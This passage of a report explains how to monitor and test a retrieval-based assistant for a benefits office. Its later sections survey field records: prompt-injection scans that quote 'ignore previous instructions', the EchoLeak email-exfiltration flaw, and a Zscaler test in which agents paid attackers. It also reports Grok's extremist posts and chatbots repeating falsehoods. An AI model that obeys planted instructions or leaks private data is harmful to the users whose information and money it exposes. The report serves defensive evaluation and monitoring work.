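A planted falsehood can mislead people who don't know about the test. In early 2024, researchers in Sweden invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). Smithsonian Magazine reports that chatbots began describing the disease as real, although the preprints' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser". According to the newsletter aicentral, the medical journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited the fake preprints and retracted it only after an inquiry from *Nature*.

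The office can avoid most of this risk in its own store by planting true statements. "This week's check phrase is copper heron 4471" cannot mislead a claimant, because it is correct and concerns only the test. If a test needs a false statement, such as the rate of an invented allowance, staff should restrict the page to test accounts. These accounts should search the same index as everyone else, because a separate test index may update at a different speed from the one claimants depend on.

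On the public web, the office cannot restrict who reads a page, and deleting the page may not remove it from answers immediately. Planting pages may also break search companies' rules. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. An office that needs a public canary should therefore put a true and trivial statement on its own website.

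Liu and colleagues' precautions are a useful model for tests that need more safeguards. They avoided health, finance, politics and public safety, kept a log of every post, and deleted their posts within four weeks of each phase. They added a research label to any post they could still edit, and later asked all ten services about the topics again to see whether any of the material remained.

A system may also behave differently when a document looks like a test. An instruction to email configuration files is suspicious on a page about bins, and a model that rejects it might follow a more plausible one. The office should vary the wording, format and location of its canaries, retire those it has used often, and keep some secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the assistant to pass.

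Labels make this harder, because a heading such as "TEST DOCUMENT" can affect the model's answers as well as alert staff. One solution is to keep the label in a field that staff can see but the retriever does not pass to the model. The office should also keep a register with an owner and an expiry date for each canary. When a canary expires, staff can delete it and ask the system for its content again to test whether the deleted text persists.

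## Monitoring and repeated testing after release

A canary shows only how the assistant handles one planted document, so the benefits office also has to monitor ordinary use and keep testing to find faults in how the assistant handles everything else.

### Signals along the pipeline

Suppose the monthly earnings limit rises from £400 to £450 in April, and a staff member types £540 into the new page. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately damaged document stores, includes number errors like this one, along with outdated values, contradictions and clutter on related topics.

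The office's logs would show that someone had added a page, but not that the page was wrong. Its vector would lie very close to that of a correct page. The retriever would start returning it for questions about the earnings limit, as designed. The replies would quote it accurately, so an automated check that compares each reply with its retrieved text would pass them. Claimants who earn £500 would be told that they still qualify, and few would complain until the office asked them to repay the money.

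| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents added, changed or deleted | Updates, and gaps where the office expected one | Whether the text is right |
| Embeddings | New topics and new ways of asking | Small edits that change an answer |
| Overlap of retrieved documents | Questions that now get different evidence | Whether the new evidence is better |
| Answers | More refusals, or claims without support in the retrieved text | Errors copied from a document |
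| Actions | Wrong recipients and skipped steps | Bad advice in a correctly addressed letter |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice | Harm that they notice late or never report |

Monitoring overlap in the retrieved documents can also raise too many alarms. In Ning and Li's experiment, almost all the retrieved documents changed while most answers stayed the same.

Checks on answers can also overlook missing information, because a reply can agree with every retrieved document and still be incomplete if the retriever missed something. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure this problem. It lists the topics that a reply and its documents cover, then has a language model write questions about topics that seem to be missing. These questions go to the same retriever, and another model call judges whether the results add anything. In a sample of 180 documents found this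 way on live traffic, people judged that 73.9% added information that the original answer lacked.

Each audited question takes 250 to 500 model calls, so Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing a sample before changing the index or retriever, rather than auditing every reply. The number of gaps is also noisy. It differed by only 0.28 per question, on average, between a weaker and a stronger retriever, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.19.

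Users who complain are not typical of all users. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote a participant who expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy to answer. A claimant may also give up without complaining if the system wrongly tells her that she does not qualify. If nobody complains about a topic, the replies may therefore be good, or claimants may have given up.

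### Tracing an answer to its documents

When a complaint arrives, the office needs to know which documents the assistant used. Shin (2026), in *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, recommends content hashes. A content hash is a short string that software computes from a file. In practice, files that differ by even one character have different hashes. The office keeps a manifest, a list of every file with its hash and upload time, and hashes the whole list to get a single fingerprint of the document store. If the fingerprints from March and October match, the documents are identical.

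Shin looked at seven evaluation tools in February 2026 and found none that could show a user which documents were in the store when a test ran. The tools recorded prompts, models, test questions and scores. An office that compares two scores from such a tool may not know whether the documents differed.

The office can also log the fingerprint, the hashes of the retrieved documents, the model version and the settings with each reply. Suppose a claimant complains in October about a reply from May. The office can find the hash of the page on the earnings limit in the log and use it to retrieve an archived copy, which gives the figure as £540. It can then search the log for every other reply that used the same page and write to those claimants too. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, count this as an advantage of retrieval over a model's memory, since retrieved evidence leaves a path that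 people can inspect.

A hash identifies a document but cannot restore it, so the office also has to keep the files. If the office stores each version only once, under that version's hash, twelve monthly snapshots that share most of their documents take up little more space than one.

Shin points out several limits. Hashes cannot find near-duplicates, because even an extra space at the end of a file changes its hash. A new chunk size can change the answers without changing any file, so the record must include the chunking settings and the embedding model. If the index lags behind the files, the record also needs a list of what the index contains. Computing the fingerprint requires reading the whole manifest, which becomes slow with hundreds of thousands of documents. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. After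 an edit, software recomputes only the hashes above the edited document, about 20 in a store of a million.

### A test for a change in the questions

Hashes show exactly which documents have changed. Questions are harder to compare, because the office sees only a sample of what claimants might ask and the questions differ every month. A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of questions could plausibly come from the same source.

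A common choice for embeddings is maximum mean discrepancy, which Gretton and colleagues set out in a 2012 paper. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is 1 when two vectors are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For March questions x and October questions y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where the averages run over pairs of different questions. If both months have the same mix, a March question is about as similar to an October question as to another March question, and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within March, 0.42 within October and 0.38 between the two. MMD² is then 0.40 + 0.42 − 0.76 = 0.06.

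To judge whether 0.06 is large, software pools all the questions, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes MMD² again, and repeats this for a total of 999 random splits. If 8 of those splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is (8 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The office would learn from the test that the questions had changed, perhaps because students had begun to write in, but not whether the assistant answered them well. With enough questions, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. If the office changes its embedding model, it must recompute the old vectors with the new model, or the test will mostly measure the difference between the two models.

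### Why repeated checks need different statistics

False alarms add up over repeated tests. If the results are independent, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

*Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on distinguishing drift in an AI judge from drift in the system it grades, measured false alarms on simulated monitoring streams. It describes the usual practice as testing the most recent results at the 5% level after every new result. This practice raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In streams with a real change, the alarm sometimes came before the change.

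The office could divide its 5% among the checks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) examines one scheme for monitoring without an end date, in which check number i gets a share proportional to 1/i². The 52nd weekly check would then have to reach a significance level of about 0.001%, so it could detect only a very large change. The scheme wastes evidence because it treats each check as new, although successive checks use much of the same data.

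Sequential tests avoid this waste by letting evidence build up. Many use e-values, which work like winnings in a fair game. Suppose caseworkers grade randomly chosen replies so the office can check whether the failure rate is still at most 6%. The office starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on a rate of 12%. Each wrong reply multiplies the stake by 12%/6% = 2, and each right reply multiplies it by 88%/94% ≈ 0.936. If the true rate is 6%, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average.

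In a game like this, the chance that a player's stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains for a related test. If the office raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that such limits still hold under optional stopping, so staff may look at the results every day and stop when they like.

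### A false-alarm rate and a detection delay

If the true failure rate rose to 12%, the office would wait about 13 working days for an alarm, at ten graded replies per day. The logarithm of the stake would grow by an average of 0.12 · ln 2 + 0.88 · ln 0.936 ≈ 0.025 per graded reply. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to trigger the alarm, which takes about 120 replies, or nearer 130 because the last step usually overshoots.

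That assumes the rate rose on the day the test began. If the assistant had first worked normally for 500 graded replies, the stake would typically have shrunk to less than 0.0001, and recovering it would take hundreds more replies. To avoid this delay, the office can start a new test with each reply and raise an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. With so many tests, a false alarm is certain eventually, so the office has to control how often false alarms occur. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the standard result that if each test has a false-alarm chance of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

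A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 replies between false alarms, which is useless. A threshold of 5,000 guarantees an average of at least 5,000 replies, or 500 days at ten replies a day, but real changes take longer to detect.

| Failure rate after the change | Average delay, in graded replies | Working days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | At most about 350 | 35 |
| 18% | At most about 125 | 13 |
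| 30% | At most about 55 | 6 |

A rise in the error rate to 8% could go unnoticed for thousands of replies, because the stake would still tend to shrink. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise derives shorter expected delays for larger rises in loss, using another method. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) names changing document collections as one cause of drift and describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In this example, if the assistant sends 100 replies a day, 35 days at an error rate of 12% instead of 6% would add about 210 wrong replies before the alarm. Grading twice as many replies a day would halve that number.

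The guarantee depends on its assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran detectors of this kind on real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends first running a monitor on clean data and counting the alarms. The office could use last winter's graded replies for this, because the rules and the assistant stayed the same during that period.

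### Change without harm

An alarm about the mix of questions and an alarm about failures call for different responses. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift benign if it leaves performance about the same, and argue that a monitor should ignore it. Their test compares the failure rate before release with the average failure rate since. It raises an alarm when

L<sub>t</sub> > U + ε.

U is an upper confidence limit on the old rate, L<sub>t</sub> is a lower limit, valid at all times simultaneously, on the average rate since release, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates allowed for the two limits.

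In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and treated a 10-point rise in errors as harmful. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did harm, though to a human eye it was arguably the mildest distortion. In another experiment, adding fog to photographs did consistent harm only at the most severe level. A monitor that detected only changes in the images would have provided no basis for treating the harmful distortions differently from the others.

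The benefits office's alarm level depends on U, and therefore on the size of its test before release. With 30 wrong replies out of 500, the measured error rate is 6%, but the upper limit U is 8.5%. If ε is 3 points, the office gets no alarm until it is confident that the rate is above 11.5%. With 300 wrong out of 5,000, U would be about 6.7% and the alarm level 9.7%. A larger test in March therefore makes monitoring more sensitive in October, though it doesn't directly measure performance on October's documents.

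The average failure rate since release can hide a recent increase. Suppose the assistant fails on 6% of its first 1,000 graded replies, and then a bad update raises the rate to 16%. If the office tolerates a rise of 5 points, the average exceeds the 11% limit only after another 1,000 replies. The office should therefore start a new average at each major update and divide its allowed chance of a false alarm among the tests.

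### Answer keys that stay current

All these tests of harm need correct grades. The obvious way to get them is continuous evaluation, which reruns a fixed set of questions on the current system. But the answer key can go out of date, faster for some sources than for others. Kuissi and colleagues found that software documentation still supported nearly all of their old answers after a year, but warn that the answers may change in a source like Wikipedia.

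In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) calculate the correct answers from live data instead of using a fixed answer key. They tested two agent skills, which are saved instructions for a task, at IBM. One divides a company's revenue among nine software applications according to their use of computing resources, and the other also compares revenue with cost. For each run, a separate program calls the same live data sources as the skill and computes the correct figures, which the software inserts into placeholders in the test cases.

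The study covered 240 runs with three models. In a later simulation, Vo and colleagues froze the most common expected values for the cost skill. In 80 of 120 runs, at least one frozen value would have been wrong by more than the permitted margin. Freezing the revenue skill's values would have caused no errors of this size, so how quickly expected values go out of date depends on the records behind them.

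The benefits office could store a question about a claimant who earns £20 more than the limit, and let software insert the current limit. The software should take the limit from the payment system or the published regulation. If it took the figure from the rules database, the typing error of £540 would appear in both the assistant's reply and the answer key, and the test would pass. The office also needs to save the figures it used, because live records can change between the reply and the grading.

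Vo and colleagues checked the agents' steps as well as their results. Of the 175 runs with correct final figures, 162 had at least one other deviation, such as skipping a required step or storing the wrong intermediate data. Some of these may be harmless, since the checks reflect what the evaluators expected and sometimes flagged ordinary helper programs. However, all 162 runs still had another deviation without the check for irrelevant programs. A result can also be correct by luck, as when the assistant quotes the right rate from an expired page because the rate did not change this year. The same step will give a wrong reply once the rate changes.

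A fixed set of questions cannot include problems nobody foresaw, so the office also needs fresh samples of its mail. Abbas and colleagues argue that evaluators should weigh errors by their consequences, because a clumsy meeting note and an unauthorized payment should not be averaged together. A simple random sample gives little information about rare but serious cases. If 2% of replies tell someone that her support will end, a random sample of 100 replies will contain about two of them. The office could instead grade 50 such replies and 50 others, then calculate the overall failure rate by giving the first group's rate a weight of 2% and the second's a weight of 98%.

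The test set also needs questions whose answers are not in the store. Shin suggests adding 10 to 20 questions that the documents do not cover, or removing some documents from a test copy of the store and asking about their contents.

### Correcting an automated judge

Caseworkers can grade only a small share of replies, and an automated judge can grade all of them but makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, the estimate is

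judge's failure rate on replies without human grades + (human rate − judge's rate) on replies with both.

Suppose the judge marks 4% of 2,000 replies as failures. On another 200 replies, caseworkers mark 7% as failures and the judge marks 5%. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor, provided caseworkers grade a random sample. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

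Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone, so the judge cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. Average alarm times ranged from about step 510 with a weak model as judge to step 450 with GPT-4.1. By default, these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make every delay longer.

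The judge's grading can also drift, for example when its supplier updates the model. If the correction uses only old human grades, the office may mistake a stricter judge for a worse assistant. It can check for this by having the judge grade the same 100 saved replies every month. Because the replies don't change, any shift in the grades beyond the usual random variation must come from the judge. Vo and colleagues reported that two of them agreed with 57 of 60 of a judge's verdicts, but they checked only one judge at one time.

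### When an agent's saved instructions break

Agents may depend on skills as well as reference documents. A skill may tell an agent to call a payment system at a certain address or use a certain version of a program. If the address changes, the skill stops working even though its text is the same. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can detect this. Of its 880 pairs, 281 contain a change that breaks a skill. The other 599 contain no change or a harmless one, such as a new version number in a comment.

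The SkillGuard monitor uses a language model to decide which details a skill relies on, then checks only those. With the best model, it found 76% of the breaks in a test where it received the details of each change, and everything it flagged was a real break. With four other models, it found between 24% and 62%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs. Ordinary automated checks, which tested every address and version they found, detected 30% of the breaks and raised false alarms on 40% of the harmless pairs.

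Fan and colleagues also tested SkillGuard on 49 real skills without specifying what had changed. Labels fixed beforehand marked 22 of the skills as out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, so its precision was 86%. Reviewers later decided that the two apparent false alarms were real breaks. SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22 labeled skills and so found only 55% of them. It was good at detecting changed addresses and versions but weaker on changes to settings and data formats, and it can miss faults that appear only when a skill runs. A month without alerts from such a monitor is therefore weak evidence that every skill still works. The office would also have to run its important skills from time to time in a test environment where they cannot pay anyone.

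### Inboxes and the web

Monitoring an inbox conflicts with the privacy of the people who write to it. Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that an organization cannot legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Divided records add to the problem, since one supplier may hold the retrieval log and another the record of what the assistant did.

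A log that stores a hash of each email instead of its text can show that two replies used the same email, but anyone who can guess the text of a short email can hash the guess and compare. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute it without a secret key. If retention rules require the office to delete an email, it can no longer rerun tests that use it. Caseworkers can grade a sample of replies before the deletion date and keep the grades without the emails. For tests it needs to repeat, the office can maintain an artificial inbox of emails from invented claimants and update it as real emails change.

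The office cannot list every document on the web, let alone hash them all. Saved copies of the pages the assistant opened are enough to trace a reply, but they don't show whether the search engine missed a better page. The office can also fetch a set of important pages every day, such as the government's page of payment rates, and compare their hashes from day to day. Many pages contain dates or advertisements that change constantly, so it should hash only the relevant part of each page.

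### Retesting on a schedule or after each change

Rao and colleagues list the timing of monitoring as an open question, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer depends on whether the office can anticipate a change.

Because the organisation controls its rules database, staff can test an edit before it affects claimants. They add the new page to a copy of the store, replay logged questions to find those that now retrieve different text, and test the system on these and some others. If the answers were checked against the payment system, this would catch the £540 error the same day. A monthly test would catch it half a month late on average, and only if it included a question about the limit.

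Tests triggered by edits cannot detect a missing edit. If parliament changes a legal limit and nobody updates the database, no test runs. The office can also run tests on the date a law takes effect. Suppliers may update a model or search engine without notice, and web pages change all the time, so the office needs scheduled tests too. An inbox changes with every letter, so testing a daily or weekly sample is more practical than testing after every change.

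Cost limits both approaches. The runs by Vo and colleagues cost $3.58 each on average, and half cost $1.23 or less. At the average price, 500 such tasks would cost about $1,800. An office could afford to run them every month but not after every email. Tests on simple letters would cost less to run, but they would not reduce the cost of caseworkers' time for grading.

Frequent testing also raises the problem of false alarms again. If the office makes 200 edits a year and tests each at the 5% level, it should expect ten false alarms a year. It could repeat each failed test on fresh questions before withdrawing an edit. If the two results are independent, the repeat test reduces false alarms to one every two years, but it will also miss some real faults.

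The office can choose how often to run scheduled tests based on how much harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose the assistant sends 100 replies each working day and a fault makes 2% of them wrong. If the test reliably finds the fault, the assistant could send up to about 40 wrong replies before a monthly test detects it, or about 10 before a weekly test does. If each wrong reply could leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, even 10 may be too many, and a caseworker should approve such replies before the assistant sends them.

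## Field records of deployed systems that changed with their sources

An office that monitors its own assistant learns about one system and has little reason to publish what it finds, so most public evidence about deployed systems comes from outsiders. Some run audits, asking the same products questions on a schedule and grading the answers. Others scan saved web pages for text aimed at AI systems, or report single incidents. An audit can estimate how often a product fails on the auditor's questions, but usually not why. A scan counts hostile pages without showing whether they did harm. An incident report can establish the cause of a failure, but not how common it is.

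### NewsGuard's recurring audit

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited leading chatbots since 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. Each audit uses ten false claims that are spreading online at the time. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), the auditors give each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In the June 2025 audit, according to Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), 94 of the 330 responses from 11 chatbots repeated the false claim, 38 gave no answer, and 198 debunked it.

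NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of false responses rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The table also includes two months in between.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
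| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots also debunked more claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, because they had stopped declining to answer. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) reports that a broader failure rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how bad a non-response is compared with a false answer. At the benefits office, an assistant that declines a question can pass it to a caseworker, so the rise in false answers would matter more.

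Part of that rise came from the chatbots answering more questions. In August 2024, they were wrong on 26% of the prompts they answered (18/69). If they had answered the rest equally well, 26% of all responses would have been false, which accounts for about half of the increase to 35%. But they may have declined the hardest questions. If they would have answered 55% of the prompts they declined incorrectly, answering more questions would explain the whole rise.

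The rate also changes a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put it at 20%, a month before it reached 35%. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the score, so one or two unusually convincing falsehoods can move the average by many points. The formula for grouped data used for canary pages also applies here. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, the 330 responses in June would be equivalent to only about 45 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 13 points instead of 5. Comparing two single months is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

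Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of responses and Gemini in 16.67%, or 3 and 5 out of 30. Even if each chatbot's 30 responses were independent, the 95% intervals would run from 2% to 27% and from 6% to 35%, so the audit can't show which was better. The change in Perplexity is harder to attribute to chance, since it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

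In January 2026 the overall rate was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same eleven products again in May, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026). Both product lists give a version for ChatGPT (5.2) but not for the other ten. If one of those ten did better or worse in May, a reader could not tell whether its supplier had changed the model, the web had changed, or the new claims were easier or harder.

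### Did web search cause the errors?

NewsGuard blames the rise on web search, arguing that chatbots now take their answers from unreliable sites, some of which Russian influence operations create for that purpose. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that over that year developers both gave the chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts. To separate the effects of these two changes, an auditor would have to put the same questions to the same chatbot with search on and off.

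Other evidence suggests that search often helps. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models checked facts poorly from memory and did better with web search, though not consistently. NewsGuard's explanation could still be right for its own questions, because it selects false claims that are circulating at the time, when few reliable pages may have addressed them.

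Researchers also disagree about how much sites built for chatbots contribute. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of Russian sites that NewsGuard describes as designed to infect AI models. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, either repeating them or not answering. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less disinformation when researchers in Manchester and Bern tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

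Alyukov and colleagues argue that such references can result from data voids, topics on which there is little credible information, rather than from manipulation. They call their own analysis small-scale. The two rates are not directly comparable, because NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures and chooses its claims differently. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a planted page has the best chance of reaching a chatbot's answer when nobody else has written about the subject, as experiments with planted pages also suggest. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason.

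Some errors do not depend on hostile sites. In June 2025, six of the eleven chatbots confirmed a false claim that flight data showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Talbot and Olson found that the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried the story. NewsGuard rates both as generally reliable, so a filter for known propaganda sites would not have removed these pages.

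### A second audit and its critics

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, none of which had appeared before December 2025. They used no malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer that repeated the falsehood did not count as a success, even if it added a useful warning further down.

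NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot as a failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. By these measures, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, although they debunked the stories most of the time. An audit of chatbots alone cannot show whether people would have been better informed without them.

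Google objected that the questions were rare and not representative of normal use. This is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as the share of all answers that are false. The objection also applies to NewsGuard's audits, since they use only false claims and a third of their prompts are malicious. But it does not affect comparisons between products that received the same questions at the same time.

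NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in answers that succeeded. Those sources may have misled the model, but they may also turn up more often for stories that few reliable outlets have covered, which would be harder to debunk anyway. A tester could check whether the sources caused the failures by saving the retrieved pages, removing the state-aligned ones, and asking the same model again.

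Publishing an audit can change the systems it measured. Google said it had already updated some of the responses, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. Repeating the same questions would partly measure these repairs. NewsGuard largely avoids this problem by using new claims in each edition, but its trend then combines changes in the chatbots, the web and the difficulty of the claims. An auditor could keep some questions secret and reuse them, just as the benefits office could run March's questions on October's documents.

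Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about the same subjects before and after it published articles on false claims about them. Multiple chatbots gave it misinformation both times. So adding a correct page to the web does not guarantee a correct answer, even if the page comes from a professional fact-checker.

The NPR and Alyukov audits each cover a single period, so neither can confirm NewsGuard's trend. NPR's audit is also not fully independent of NewsGuard, which supplied the false stories and fact checks and put the questions to the chatbots, while NPR graded the answers.

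### Counting pages with instructions for AI systems

To find out how much hostile text an agent might encounter, Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from its October 2025 edition for almost 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, so they checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

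An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every four months. But agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker can push a page up the search results for a chosen topic. The archive also contains no private inboxes, so the figure doesn't cover the benefits office's letters from landlords.

Khodayari and colleagues classified 15,387 instructions, including those from additional pages found through two other search services. Most were not attempts to steal anything, and some had more than one aim.

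| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote the instructions were therefore site owners trying to keep AI systems away from their material. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. In tests of page summaries, small models obeyed the instructions in only 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

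The pages also changed over time. Of those that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained injected instructions. That figure does not show how long a new instruction usually lasts, because the sample left out every page whose owner had removed the text before October 2025. The researchers got a better idea in January 2026, when they revisited pages with instructions in their HTML elements and found that about a third of those instructions were gone. Live-web tests in October and January could therefore expose an agent to noticeably different hostile text.

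In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026), of the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from September 2026, a tenth of that month's Common Crawl. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page. Browsers do not display them, but an agent's software may pass them to the model. Andrews found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. Almost all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a file that describes the site for AI agents. Only 30 sites had a header containing an attempted injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

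This does not mean that injections have become rarer since 2025, because Andrews searched only headers and counted sites, whereas Khodayari and colleagues searched whole pages and counted individual instructions. Estimating a trend requires repeating the same scan, as Google has done. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying numbers, the percentage does not show how common such pages are.

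All these counts could be too low. A keyword search misses unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues note that theirs may also miss instructions in languages other than English. A site can also show hostile text only to the agents it wants to attack. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. These sites could have used that classification to send bots different pages, though they did not necessarily do so. A tester who checks a page in an ordinary browser may therefore see different text than the agent does.

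Investigators who examine a few sites closely can learn more about intent. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten verified cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers two campaigns that another security company, Zscaler, documented in July 2026. In one, a fake documentation page contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 license key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. In the other, a site posing as the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained instructions for agents to treat the site as the authoritative source.

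Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 different models. Four models made the payment. Two others classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. Whether an agent passes such a test can therefore depend on which other documents it has. The tests do not show how many agents outside Zscaler's laboratory paid the attackers.

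### Grok and the web pages about Grok

In early July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself, and said the update had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier posts, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged this in mid-July. It also acknowledged that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. The company responded by changing the instructions in Grok's prompt.

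The model's release and the change in the web came so close together that comparing answers from before and after would not have been enough to separate their effects. xAI could identify the cause because it could see what Grok had searched for. Users had found the faults by asking simple questions.

A tester who asked Grok 4 for its surname in June would not have got this answer, because the joke did not exist yet. But the tester could have seen in the search log that the model searched the web for facts about itself, and could have tested it on pages containing an insulting nickname. The model's tendency to look up Musk's opinions did not depend on any recent event, so a tester could have found it before release by asking about controversial subjects.

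### EchoLeak: one email in the document store

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Aim Security made it public in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, Copilot could put confidential information in a web address. The employee's software would then open the address without a click, sending the information to the attacker.

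The EchoLeak attack required only one new email, with no change to the model or to Copilot's settings. Aim's researchers found the flaw by deliberately attacking the product. Microsoft fixed it in its own service and said that no customers had been affected, so the case is evidence of a serious weakness but not of actual theft.

A test on ordinary email would almost certainly have missed the flaw, but skilled attackers could have found it before release because it was already in the design. A reviewer could also have seen the danger without writing a hostile email, because Copilot, like the benefits assistant, had access to private data, read text from outsiders and could send information out.

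### False memories and delayed effects

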